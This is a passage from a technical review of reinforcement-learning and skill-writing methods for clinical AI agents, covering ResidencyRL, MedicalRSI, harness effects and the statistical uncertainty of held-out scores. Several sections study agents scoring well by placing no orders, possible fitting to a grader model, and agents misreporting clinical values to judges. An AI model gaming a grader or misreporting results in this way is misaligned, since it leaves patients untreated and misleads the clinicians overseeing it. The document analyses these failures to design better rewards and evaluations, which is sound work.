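*ResidencyRL*, by Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), is the exception to this pattern. They used GRPO to train Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much stronger model, to interview simulated patients by text, reach a diagnosis and write a management plan. Another Gemini model graded each consultation against a detailed rubric. The training set contained about 57,000 cases covering 81 conditions, and some of the simulated patients conceal facts or play down an emergency.

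After training, the share of consultations that produced a good list of possible diagnoses rose from 86.4% to 88.4% on new cases of the same kind, and from 81.0% to 88.0% with difficult patients. On AgentClinic, an external test with different simulated patients, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.2 points on exam-style cases and by 6.5 points on cases from real hospital records. On CRAFT-MD, also external, accuracy rose by 4.7 points when the model had to question the patient and name the diagnosis in its own words. It fell by 0.5 points when the model read the full case and chose from a list.

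Liévin and colleagues do not describe any of these external gains as statistically significant on its own. This seems too cautious for the 4.7-point gain, because it was measured on 1,273 cases and the two confidence intervals barely overlap. Each AgentClinic gain was measured on about 200 cases and could be due to chance.

The trained model scored higher than the original in 42.9% of 300 cancer cases and lower in 18.6%, although its training had included no cancer cases. It also improved significantly in five of six categories on a test with three visits per patient. The Gemini model that graded both tests had also supplied the training rewards, so some of the gain may come from fitting that grader's scoring. That cannot explain all of the gain, because clinicians who did not know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 consultations from a third set of cases.

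### Why some gains travel further than others

The table sets the gains side by side, in points. The scales differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

| Study and model | Gain on familiar tasks | What is new in the other test | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 27.7 | Task type | 18.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.5 | Task type | −5.0 |
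| Wang and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B | 49.6 | Task type | 31.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B (SQL) | 38.1 | Form of query | 23.4 |
| Xi and colleagues, 3B model | 50.7 | Whole environment | 3.3 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7B model | 41.5 | Whole environment | 3.4 |
| Liévin and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.0 and 7.0 | Patients and test (AgentClinic) | 4.2 and 6.5 |

In every row but the last, training helped much more on familiar tasks than on new ones. Gains on new tasks were usually larger when those tasks shared more with the familiar ones, but Qwen3.5-4B lost accuracy on new task types even in the environment where it had trained. Frew and colleagues' fine-tuned models fit the usual pattern, improving on new queries about familiar resources and getting worse on unfamiliar resources.

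*ResidencyRL* differs mainly in what it counts as new. A consultation about cancer has the same steps as one about chest pain: the model asks questions, narrows down the possibilities and makes a plan. Training most improved the thoroughness of the questions, which is useful with any patient. On the AgentClinic cases from hospital records, the trained model's consultations averaged 15.8 turns, up from 11.2. By contrast, an agent that moves from the magnesium order to the QTc protocol has to carry out different steps under a different rule, and it will not learn them from thoroughness alone. Scores on familiar cases in *ResidencyRL* were also high from the start, which left little room for a gap between familiar and new cases to develop.

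The variety of the training cases may also matter. Wang and colleagues trained on 520 tasks of 26 types, about a hundredth of the number of cases in *ResidencyRL*. More patients of the same types probably add little. When Frew and colleagues increased the number of patients in their training data from 10 to 100, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on clinicians' phrasings rose only from 70% to 73%.

It is less clear whether training on more task types would help. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on the shopping site and then in a second environment. Its gain in the crafting game, which it had never practised, grew from 7 points to between 10 and 16, depending on the second environment. But a model trained on the crafting game and then the grid world scored 23.0 on the shopping site, down from 38.3 after the crafting game alone. The second round of training barely affected skills already learned.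 A model trained on the shopping site scored 86.5 there, and 86.3 after further training on the crafting game. A hospital could therefore probably train an agent on a new task type without losing the old ones, but it could not assume that each added type makes the agent better at the next. Training the same model on 5, 10 and 20 clinical task types and testing it on the same held-out ones would show directly whether more types help.

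## Adapting to a new task type from its first failures

Training an agent on more task types does not reliably prepare it for a new one. Instead, the agent can attempt a few tasks of the new type, review its mistakes, and write itself a skill before the real work starts. Its weights stay fixed during this process, so a hospital could repeat it whenever a new protocol arrives. In MedicalRSI, Wang and colleagues train a model in advance to do this well.

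### One model in two roles

The model has two roles, which differ only in the prompt. The solver carries out tasks, and the improver reads some of the solver's attempts at one task type and writes a skill for that type. The improver gets at most five failed attempts, chosen to cover different mistakes, and usually no more than two successful ones for contrast. Each attempt comes with the instruction, all requests and replies, and whether it succeeded, plus a partial score if it failed. The improver never sees the correct answers or the grader's individual checks.

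Each skill lists when to use it, the steps in order, and the mistakes to avoid. *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026) describes a similar medical agent, but its skills are not written from attempts that reach the step limit. MedicalRSI can learn from such attempts, which helps on tasks where long lists of results use up its eight actions.

Training takes ten rounds. In each round, the solver attempts the 20 training tasks of 13 task types without a skill. The improver then writes eight skills for each type, and the solver retries every task with each skill for its type and twice more without a skill. GRPO then rewards the solver for solving tasks and the improver for writing useful skills. Both roles share weights, so each update changes both.

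The skills also let GRPO learn from tasks that the model always fails without them. In the last round, the model failed all eight attempts on 3% of the training tasks with skills, compared with 19% under reinforcement learning alone. Training also stored some of the lessons in the model's weights. When the model worked without a skill on tasks it had failed before, it repeated the same mistake 42% of the time instead of 68%.

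### How the reward treats missed orders

Many of the skills do harm. In the first five rounds, 29% of them made the solver worse than having no skill, and in the last five rounds 16% still did. The improver's reward is therefore the gain that a skill brings over acting without it:

R = average over kinds of patient of [mean score with the skill − mean score without it] − length penalty

A solved task scores 1. A failed task scores a quarter of the share of checks it passed, so at most 0.25. The penalty applies to skills longer than 1,500 characters.

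If some patients in a task type need an order and others do not, the two groups count equally, regardless of their size. In an invented example that leaves out partial credit and the length penalty, 16 of 20 patients need no order and four do. Without a skill, the solver handles 12 of the 16 and two of the four correctly.

| Skill | No order needed | Order needed | Gain over all 20 patients | Gain with equal weight |
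|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Report the value and order nothing" | 12 → 16 | 2 → 0 | (4 − 2)/20 = 0.10 | (4/16 − 2/4)/2 = −0.125 |
| "Check the date, then place any order before finishing" | 12 → 12 | 2 → 4 | (0 + 2)/20 = 0.10 | (0 + 2/4)/2 = 0.25 |

A simple average rates the two skills equally, although the first leaves every patient who needs treatment untreated. With equal weights, the first skill loses reward and the second gains reward.

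### The potassium case

On a new task type, the trained model attempts ten tasks, writes 16 skills based on its graded attempts, and then retries the tasks with each skill. When it writes the skills, its input also includes those stored for the three training task types with the most similar instructions. The reported score is the average over the 16 skills, which is what a hospital could expect if it picked one at random.

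Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the held-out potassium check. The agent must order an ECG and a repeat test if the patient's latest potassium value from the last 24 hours is above 5.5 mmol/L. In the example in the paper, the solver without a skill requested all the patient's potassium values, ignored the 24-hour window, and finished with no answer and no orders. It passed 2 of the grader's 11 checks.

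The model then wrote a skill that limits the search to the 24 hours before the time given in the task and retrieves up to 1,000 results at once to avoid paging. The skill contains instructions to choose the newest value by measurement time and compare it with 5.5, a template for each order, and a warning that mentioning an order in the final answer does not place it. With this skill, the solver passed all 11 checks for the same patient.

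The case shows that a skill can repair several mistakes at once, but it is a favourable example. The agent solved seven of the ten potassium tasks without the skill and nine with it, so the printed failure was one of only three. The task also states the codes for both orders, which an agent could not have worked out from its failures. The skills stored for the haemoglobin and glucose checks, which have almost the same structure, already contain very similar order templates and were probably among the three references.

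In the other held-out type with a printed skill, average blood glucose over a day, the number of solved tasks rose from six to nine. Without skills, the solver managed 13 of the 20 tasks in these two types but only 13 of the 40 in the other four.

### Results with Qwen3.5-9B

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by several combinations of skill writer and solver. Each of these writers read graded attempts at the task type in question.

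| Who writes the skills | Who does the tasks | Familiar types | Held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 40.8 | 20.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 49.5 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 53.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained only to write skills | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| Nobody | MedicalRSI | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| MedicalRSI | MedicalRSI | 89.5 | 66.1 |

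MedicalRSI scores 46.1 points higher than the untrained model on held-out types. Training the solver accounts for 23.3 points of that gain, and the skill accounts for the other 22.8. MedicalRSI also raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on held-out types from 31.7% before training to 57.5%, whereas ordinary GRPO training lowered it.

Reading its own failures did not help the untrained model on held-out types. Other studies have also found that models often write poor skills for themselves. In *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three strong agents wrote skills before attempting office, science and programming tasks, and then scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Skills curated by people raised the same agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Those agents had no failures to learn from, but writing skills after an attempt does not always help either. In *EvoClawBench* (Peng,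 Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote skills after a first attempt and then started the same task afresh. In one harness, MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 91.0% to 94.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.8% to 1.0%. DeepSeek had produced no skills in that condition, so the drop came from the process of writing and reusing skills rather than from bad advice in them.

The comparison in MedicalRSI slightly favors familiar types over held-out ones. For most familiar types, the solver uses a stored skill selected during training, while the held-out score averages over all 16 candidates. A version trained and tested without stored skills scored 80.9% on familiar types and 62.1% on held-out types, which narrows the gap from 23.4 points to 18.8.

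### Which parts matter on unseen types

Wang and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time.

| Part removed | Familiar types | Held-out types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| Initial fine-tuning on skills | 76.2 | 40.2 |
| Shared weights for the two roles | 85.1 | 58.1 |
| Stored skills | 80.9 | 62.1 |
| Feedback on the first attempts | 89.4 | 63.0 |
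| Skills at test time | 70.0 | 43.3 |

The initial fine-tuning uses skills that GPT-6.1-Sol wrote for the 26 training types, mostly ones that helped the untrained model solve at least two more tasks. On held-out types, removing this fine-tuning lowers the score by 25.9 points, while removing the reinforcement learning lowers it by 13.0. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning mainly as a way to speed up the reinforcement learning. They credit the reinforcement learning with most of the gain, which is true of the overall score, where familiar types dominate. Every version had the same ten rounds, so a longer run might make up for the missing fine-tuning. As tested, much of the ability to adapt to a new type depends on examples from a stronger model.

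### Skills for other models

The trained improver can also write skills for models that a hospital can't train. Wang and colleagues had it read the failures of seven other models and write skills for each. All seven improved, by 16.8 to 32.3 points, with Claude Sonnet 5 gaining 23.7 and GPT-6.1-Sol gaining 16.8. The improver's reinforcement learning accounted for 6.5 to 17.6 points of the gain, depending on the model. These gains appear to cover all 32 task types together, and the improver had trained on 26 of them, so the gains are weaker evidence about new task types than the held-out scores are.

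The 9B model's advantage over GPT-6.1-Sol probably comes from practice with this server and grader rather than from knowing more medicine. The order reverses on the SQL benchmark, where an untrained solver reached 55.8% on held-out types with skills from GPT-6.1-Sol and 45.0% with skills from a 9B model trained only to write them.

Training also affects how well a solver uses skills written by another model. When GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the skills, MedicalRSI's solver gained 10.7 points overall, while the solver trained with ordinary GRPO gained only 0.7 from almost the same starting score. A hospital that plans to add skills later should therefore check that its agent can still benefit from them after training.

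### The type is no longer unseen

MedicalRSI reaches 66.1% accuracy after graded practice on the new task type. At first encounter it scores 43.3%, only three tasks out of 60 more than the 38.3% of the model trained with ordinary GRPO, so most of its lead on held-out types comes from adapting afterward. GRASP's 31.7% with an untrained Qwen3.5-9B is also a first-encounter score, so the fair comparison is with MedicalRSI's 43.3%.

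The protocol comes from *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a separate 9B model to edit the code of an agent's harness. Each edit is rewarded by the change in the agent's success when it repeats the same batch of tasks. The paper calls this a "same-batch, transductive objective", meaning that the method improves on the same tasks used to score it. The edits raised an untrained agent's average success from 44.3% to 53.6% across a shopping site, a simulated household and a database.

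In MedicalRSI, this repetition matters little, since skills written from 20 separate tasks of the same type still reached 65.0%.

### Adapting without a grader

In both versions, a program graded the practice attempts. To grade attempts at a new protocol, a hospital would have to write such a program or have a clinician check them by hand. The improver may not need these grades to write a good skill. Without them, MedicalRSI's held-out accuracy fell only from 66.1% to 63.0%, about two tasks out of 60. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to 21.7% for Reflexion, a method in which an untrained model comments on its failures and tries again. MedicalRSI had already learned what failure looks like in this environment from graded attempts at 26 other task types, so the result doesn't show that a hospital could do without graders altogether.

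The hospital must also decide which of the 16 skills to use. Wang and colleagues tested two rules that need no grader, called the vote and the pick. In the vote, the solver runs every skill on each task and keeps the most common combination of orders and answer. In the pick, the solver uses half the tasks to find the skill that agrees most often with the majority, then applies that skill to the other half.

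| Skill writer and solver | One random skill | Pick | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalRSI | 66.1 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Trained writer, untrained solver | 52.7 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Untrained writer and solver | 18.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 |

These are held-out scores in percent. Voting helps when most skills lead to the right result, but it makes things worse when most share the same mistake. Without a grader, a hospital can't tell which is the case. The writers had also seen grades before writing these skills. A hospital without a grader would need voting among skills written without feedback, and Wang and colleagues do not report a score for that. In a live record system, the software would also have to hold back all 16 sets of orders until the vote was over.

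Another language model could judge the practice attempts. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, six models judged correct MedAgentBench runs and copies with one planted error. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the errors, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. Routine monitoring would still have a serious problem with false warnings, because if only 1% of runs contained an error, 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct. First attempts at a new task type fail far more often, so more of the warnings would be correct. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, flagged 85% of the faulty runs and 3% of the correct ones. At those rates, and with 57% of first attempts failing, about 97% of its warnings would be correct.

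However, real failures may be harder to judge than planted ones. The majority caught only 35% of the runs in which an agent misreported a clinical value, and wrong final answers are common on unseen task types. A hospital that writes its own grader also has to check both the agent's queries and its orders, as Wang and colleagues' scoring does. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs from which the study had deleted a required laboratory lookup.

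Feedback probably matters more if the agent revises its skills repeatedly. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills for office tasks over four rounds. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model relied on its own review, but kept rising when it got hints from a teacher model that could see human-written skills. Across the whole benchmark, human-written skills scored 74.5%, and no method of generating skills scored above 38.8%. For a short protocol such as the potassium check, a hospital might do best to write the skill itself, an option that Wang and colleagues did not test.

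### Skills that lead to no orders

An agent can look successful on a new protocol because most patients need no order. Wang and colleagues therefore counted how often a skill led to no orders for any patient in a task type where at least one patient needed one. The table also gives accuracy on the 110 test tasks that need an order and on 143 that need none. All values are percentages, and where no stored skill exists, they are based on one randomly chosen skill.

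| Skill writer | Solver | No order in the whole type | Order needed | No order needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | Untrained | 57.9 | 23.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Untrained | 44.7 | 29.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning | Untrained | 43.4 | 29.5 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning and GRPO | Untrained | 28.6 | 42.4 | 82.0 |
| MedicalRSI | MedicalRSI | 0.7 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

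The other methods do reasonably well on patients who need no order and badly on those who do. Picking a skill by agreement can widen this gap, because attempts that do nothing match more easily than attempts whose orders differ in a detail. Picking by agreement raises the first figure in the table from 57.9% to 71.6%.

These omissions could harm patients. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark built on clinical consultations, estimates that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of its cases. Most of the models' severe errors on the benchmark were also omissions.

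None of the ablations removes the equal weighting of patients, so they don't show whether it contributes to MedicalRSI's 0.7%. The competing methods used an untrained solver, which may have failed to place orders that its skill called for. Most of the tasks belong to familiar types, so the 0.7% is weak evidence of how MedicalRSI handles new protocols. On held-out types, MedicalRSI made an error with orders in 21.8% of its attempts, compared with 7.7% on familiar ones. These errors include wrong and unnecessary orders as well as missing ones.

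### The cost of a new type

Adapting to a new type costs tokens once, and each later task then costs slightly less, because a solver with a clear procedure needs fewer steps. On average, the ten first attempts take 127,024 tokens and writing one skill takes 10,409. Each later task takes 12,965 tokens, compared with 13,947 for the GRPO-trained model without skills. The number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

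(127,024 + 10,409) / (13,947 − 12,965) ≈ 140

These averages include five familiar types that had no stored skill. For the six held-out types alone, the average break-even point is 88 tasks. Picking a skill requires trying all 16 on the ten tasks, which adds about two million tokens and raises the average break-even point to 2,258 tasks. Voting never breaks even because it runs every later task 16 times.

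A hospital that receives two requests of a new type per week would take about ten months to reach 88 tasks, but accuracy improves from the first patient after the skill is in place. The token counts exclude the original training and the time spent grading the practice attempts. For a rare protocol, a clinician's time to check ten attempts may well cost more than the tokens.

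## When the interface or the database changes

MedicalRSI adapts to a new protocol on a server where it has already practised. If a hospital also changes its record system, the agent must handle new tool formats, codes and tables. It may then have chosen the right order but sent the request in the wrong format, so a low score does not show that the clinical task was too hard.

### Skills moved to another benchmark

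Moll and colleagues took the skills that gpt-oss-120b had learned on one benchmark and gave them to the same model on others. One of these was *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), which was built from 2,931 questions from clinicians about real hospital records. The table shows accuracy in percent over five repetitions. The MedAgentBench columns exclude the two held-out task types in each version.

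| Skills learned on | MedAgentBench version 1 | MedAgentBench version 2 | FHIR-AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6 ± 3.9 | 61.1 ± 4.6 | 51.5 ± 2.2 |
| MedAgentBench version 1 | 88.8 ± 5.8 | 78.1 ± 7.8 | 47.2 ± 6.7 |
| MedAgentBench version 2 | 51.6 ± 6.8 | 76.9 ± 4.0 | 45.7 ± 9.4 |
| FHIR-AgentBench | 45.3 ± 4.4 | 67.2 ± 8.8 | 58.2 ± 3.4 |
| DBBench (non-clinical SQL) | 38.5 ± 2.4 | 57.8 ± 7.2 | 48.3 ± 3.1 |

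Skills learned on version 1 helped on version 2 as much as skills learned on version 2 itself. The two versions share a server, patients and an action format, so only the task types changed. This result covers eight task types, so it is broader evidence of transfer to unseen types than the two glucose queries. Two of the eight, the catheter and thyroid protocols, rarely need an order, but the model without skills could benefit from that too. Skills learned on version 2 added only 11.0 points on version 1, compared with 48.2 for skills learned on version 1.

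On FHIR-AgentBench, skills from either version lowered the score. Moll and colleagues attribute this to malformed calls. The MedAgentBench skills prescribe GET and POST requests written as text, while an agent on FHIR-AgentBench calls Python tools and answers in free text. The explanation is plausible, but they did not count the malformed calls, and the losses amount to only three to five of the 80 test tasks, less than the spread between repetitions. Skills about SQL queries also lowered the score, by 3.2 points, so any unsuitable text in the prompt may do similar harm.

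FHIR-AgentBench differs from MedAgentBench in more than its tool format. It uses different patients, has no tasks that involve placing orders, and uses a language model to grade answers. A skill that makes the agent return a bare number instead of a sentence earns points under MedAgentBench's exact-match grading, but it probably doesn't help when the grader accepts either form.

### One model, two harnesses

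GPT-4.1 solved 91.0% of the version 1 tasks when run in the agent that Chen and colleagues built for MedAgentBench v2, but only 45.5% in Moll and colleagues' harness without skills. The second figure excludes two of the ten task types, both glucose queries, on which GPT-4.1 scored 0.3%. Including them would lower the figure to about 36% and widen the gap to about 55 points.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tools and a planning prompt, both designed around the same ten task types. In Moll and colleagues' harness, the model writes each request itself, has eight actions, and starts with no advice about the tasks. Neither team changed these parts one at a time, so the results do not show how much each affects the score.

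GRASP's skills raised GPT-4.1 to 84.9% on the eight familiar types without any change to the tools or the action limit. This suggests that much of what the model lacked was information that fits in a prompt, such as how to write a request or an answer. The gap is much smaller on version 2, at about 15 points over all ten types. Those tasks are less ambiguous and many reward inaction, so knowing the environment probably matters less.

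Mantravadi and colleagues report a more extreme mismatch. Claude 4.6 scored 27.6% on their corrected tasks in the original harness, which rejected 443 of 554 replies because of their format. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, solved 93.7% of the original tasks in the Cura 1T team's harness. The model versions and tasks differ, but the 27.6% is a poor measure of whether Claude can follow a protocol.

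GPT-5.5 solved 78.7% of the 508 tasks in the original harness. With the same FHIR tools provided as named functions, it solved only about 16% of the 401 training tasks. The choice of tasks can't explain this drop, because the training tasks are part of the 508. Even if GPT-5.5 solved all 107 other tasks in the original harness, it must have solved at least 73% of the training tasks there.

Mantravadi and colleagues argue that named functions are more demanding because they test a model's native use of tools. The Cura 1T evaluation casts doubt on this explanation, because GPT-5.5 also used native tool calls there and scored 89.4% on the original tasks. The cause is more likely something particular to this implementation of named functions. The format also affects how the training results should be interpreted. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 34.1% using the named functions, and GPT-5.5 scored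 lower than that with them, although it scored 78.7% in a different format.

### How much the harness usually matters

A few striking cases don't show how large harness effects usually are. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks. The tasks cover clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, data workflows and browser work in hospital portals. Each model ran three times in each harness, with the same context window and time limit. The team then split each average score into parts:

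score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

Averaged over the four kinds of task, differences between models account for 58% of the variance, differences between harnesses for 12%, interactions between models and harnesses for 12%, and variation between repeated runs for 18%. An interaction means that a harness suits one model better than another. On the questions about long histories, harnesses and their interactions with models together account for 40% of the variance.

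Two models on the browser tasks show why the interaction needs its own term.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 26% |

Moving from Codex to Claude Code raises Qwen's score by 5 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 26. A hospital that had tested the two harnesses only with Qwen would underestimate the gain for gpt-oss-120b.

Many of the lost points come from runs that produce no answer. On calculations and history questions, the share of runs that produced an answer differed between harnesses by as much as 54 points for the same model. On questions that the model answered in every harness, scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points.

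All five harnesses are finished products, so the 12% may understate the effect of a badly matched interface. Wang, Zhao and Ding also built a harness in which they could change one part at a time. In one version, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a wrapper. Qwen found the tools but called them directly by name, and the harness rejected such calls in 95 of 96 calculation runs. Qwen's score stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens. gpt-oss-120b lost 15 points on the browser tasks, although the loss varied by almost 15 points between repetitions.

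Agents can also do better with a harness, which is software that tracks their progress, checks that their actions took effect and helps them recover from errors. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) ran eight agents on 342 tasks with and without a harness, keeping the prompt, tools and budget the same. With the harness, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts rose in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The comparison tested the harness as a whole, so it does not show which part a hospital would need.

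### From MIMIC-III to eICU

Wang and colleagues tested MedicalRSI on a change of database. They trained agents to answer questions with SQL queries on MIMIC-III and then, without training the weights further, ran them on eICU, a critical-care database with records from 160 US hospitals and a different table layout. MedicalRSI answered 37.2% of the eICU questions correctly, 11.0 percentage points more than the untrained agent and 4.7 more than the next best method.

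The same method had reached 89.0% on MIMIC-III. The untrained agent scored 26.2% on eICU, close to its 28.1% on the familiar question types of MIMIC-III, so the new questions don't seem much harder for an untrained model. Training added more than 60 points on MIMIC-III but only 11 on eICU. Some of what the agent had stored, such as its SQL tools, could hardly have carried over. A tool that lists diagnoses with their names, for example, depends on how a database names and links its tables.

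Even the 11 points partly reflect graded practice on eICU, because the model wrote its skills from failures there. The records from 160 hospitals cover varied patients and care practices, but they all share one layout, so the test covers only one new database structure.

A cleaner test would run one agent on the same questions with two versions of the same records, to measure the effect of the layout while the clinical content stays constant. The material for this test exists, because Lee, Bach and colleagues adapted questions written for an SQL database to a FHIR version of the same patients' records. The SQL version had all text in lower case, while the FHIR records contain both "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam". An agent that filters by one spelling can miss doses recorded under the other, even if it interprets the question correctly.

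### Questions that the record cannot answer

An agent can still fail on a familiar question in a familiar database if the evidence is missing. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,486 pairs of questions about the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. In each pair, the "clean" question has an answer, and the "noise" question differs in one condition that makes it unanswerable. The required record may be absent, a value in it may be missing or contradict the question, or the records may not be related in the way the question assumes.

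In one example, the agent must find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The patient received 10 units at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00, and no insulin followed. The correct answer is that no such dose exists. An agent that reports the 10 units has found a real dose, but one given before the high potassium result.

Across seven large models, average success fell from 62.2% on clean questions to 37.9% on noise questions. A model's clean score is a poor guide to its noise score. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 83.4% of the clean questions and 58.4% of the noise questions, while Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 82.4% and 37.1%. An agent can't pass by refusing every question, because it must show evidence from its own searches that a condition fails, and it still has to answer the clean questions.

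Telling the models to check the evidence changed their scores on noise questions by between −0.5 and +6.1 points. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a much larger effect, raising Qwen3-14B's score from 12.1% to 70.4% on clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on noise questions. Half of the test pairs come from question structures kept out of training, so these averages mix familiar and unseen types.

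Despite the name, Qiao and colleagues put the noise in the question and leave the database unchanged. The 24-point drop therefore measures how agents handle unsupported requests, not how they perform when a hospital's records get messier.

### The same question with a different chart

Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, keep the question fixed and change the chart. They made 18,000 tasks from 18 templates and the charts of 225 synthetic patients. A typical question is whether a patient received a vaccine at the last completed visit. The chart then takes one of four forms:

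| Vaccination records for the visit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| One marked "completed" | Supported |
| One marked "not-done" | Refuted |
| None that qualifies | Insufficient evidence |
| One of each | Conflicting evidence |

To pass, the agent must give the right label, cite exactly the records that justify it and, where the task requires it, complete the search. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 3,600 tasks twice with the same patients, questions and tools, once with the plain question and once with an added note that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished". The note raised success by 10.6 points, from 40.7% to 51.3%.

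The same note lowered accuracy on charts with insufficient evidence, where the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. An agent that searches for "completed" visits finds none and reports insufficient evidence, which is sometimes right by accident. Once it finds the visit, it has to interpret the chart, and its mistakes in doing so become visible. A second experiment with 48 new patients and two models reproduced both changes, although the note's benefit varied across the models tested.

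A hospital that corrects a search error may therefore see some scores fall even though the agent now reads more of the relevant record. Checking only the final label would not show how much of the record the agent read. Similarly, MedAgentBench can pass an agent that does nothing for a patient who needs nothing, whether or not the agent checked the record.

### Varying one factor at a time

Each factor needs a comparison in which the others stay fixed.

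| Factor | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | The magnesium order becomes the potassium order | Server, patients, tools, grader |
| Interface | Text requests become function calls | Tasks, records, grader |
| Database | The same records move to other tables and codes | Questions, patients, tools |
| Evidence | One record in the chart changes | Question, correct procedure |

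A team has to test all four combinations of old and new interface and database, because changing both can lower an agent's score by more than the sum of the two separate drops. The scores below are invented.

| | Familiar task type | New task type |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 85% | 65% |
| New interface | 60% | 25% |

The new task type alone lowers the agent's score by 20 points, and the new interface alone lowers it by 25. If these losses added up, the agent would score 40% with both changes, but it scores 25%, 15 points lower. The extra loss could occur because the agent uses its few actions on rejected calls and has none left to work out the unfamiliar steps.

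In GRASP's transfer tests, Moll and colleagues moved skills to new tasks in both the old format and a new one, but they did not run the familiar MedAgentBench tasks through FHIR-AgentBench's Python tools. That run would show whether the change in format alone lowers performance.

A hospital can easily use a test server to check how an agent handles a familiar task in a new record system. Before it tries the agent on the potassium order there, it can run the magnesium order, which the agent already handles in the old system. If the magnesium order fails, the log of rejected calls is the first place to look.

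## Why scores on held-out task types are so uncertain

The same agent can get very different scores on different sets of held-out task types, even when the server, patients, tools and grader stay the same. Wang and colleagues first tested the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on six held-out task types, where it solved 20.0% of the tasks. On the fifteen types they wrote later, it solved 38.4%. The model and prompt were the same both times, but the score rose by 18.4 points, about as much as GRPO training had raised it on the first six types (18.3 points).

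Chance can affect a held-out score in three ways. A study tests only a few of the many task types a hospital might need, and a different selection could have been easier or harder. It also tests only a few patients per task type, and some patients' records are harder to work with than others. If the agent was trained on other task types, its score also depends on random choices made during training, so another training run could have produced a different score. Testing more patients reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of patients.

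### How much 60 tasks can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a larger population and shows how to calculate the uncertainty of a score when the questions come in related groups. To the usual variance he adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which is large if the agent tends to get both right or both wrong. With equal groups, his formula reduces to a standard result for clustered data:

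Var(score) = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here p is the agent's accuracy, n is the total number of test tasks, m is the number of tasks per type, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two tasks of the same type. The first factor is the variance the score would have if all tasks were independent. The part in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance becomes because tasks are grouped by type. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

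ρ is the correlation between an agent's results on tasks of the same type. Two agents can each solve 30 of 60 tasks, split evenly across six types, and still have very different values of ρ. If one agent solves five of the ten tasks in every type, knowing a task's type does not help predict the result, and ρ is about zero. If the other solves every task in three types and none in the rest, ρ is 1, and its 60 results are only as informative as six independent ones. With ρ = 0.5 and 50% accuracy, an agent that has solved one task of a type has a 75% chance of solving another of the same type.

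For a test of six types with ten tasks each, 50% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the tasks were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 points.
2. The design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5.
3. The 60 tasks therefore carry as much information as 60 / 5.5 ≈ 11 independent ones.
4. The standard error is 6.5 × √5.5 ≈ 15 points.

With only six task types, a 95% confidence interval should use the t-distribution's multiplier of 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, which makes the interval wider. If measured accuracy were 50%, the interval for accuracy on the wider population of task types would run from about 11% to 89%.

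The table applies the same assumptions to other designs.

| Test | Tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 types of 30 | 60 | 15.5 | 4 | 25 points |
| 6 types of 10 | 60 | 5.5 | 11 | 15 points |
| 15 types of 30 | 450 | 15.5 | 29 | 9 points |
| 45 types of 10 | 450 | 5.5 | 82 | 5.5 points |

The first row matches GRASP's held-out test on each version of MedAgentBench, the second matches MedicalRSI's six types, and the third matches its fifteen further types. With 450 tasks to spend, a team learns much more from 45 types of ten than from 15 types of thirty. Writing k for the number of types and rearranging the formula shows why:

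Var(score) = p(1 − p) × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/n]

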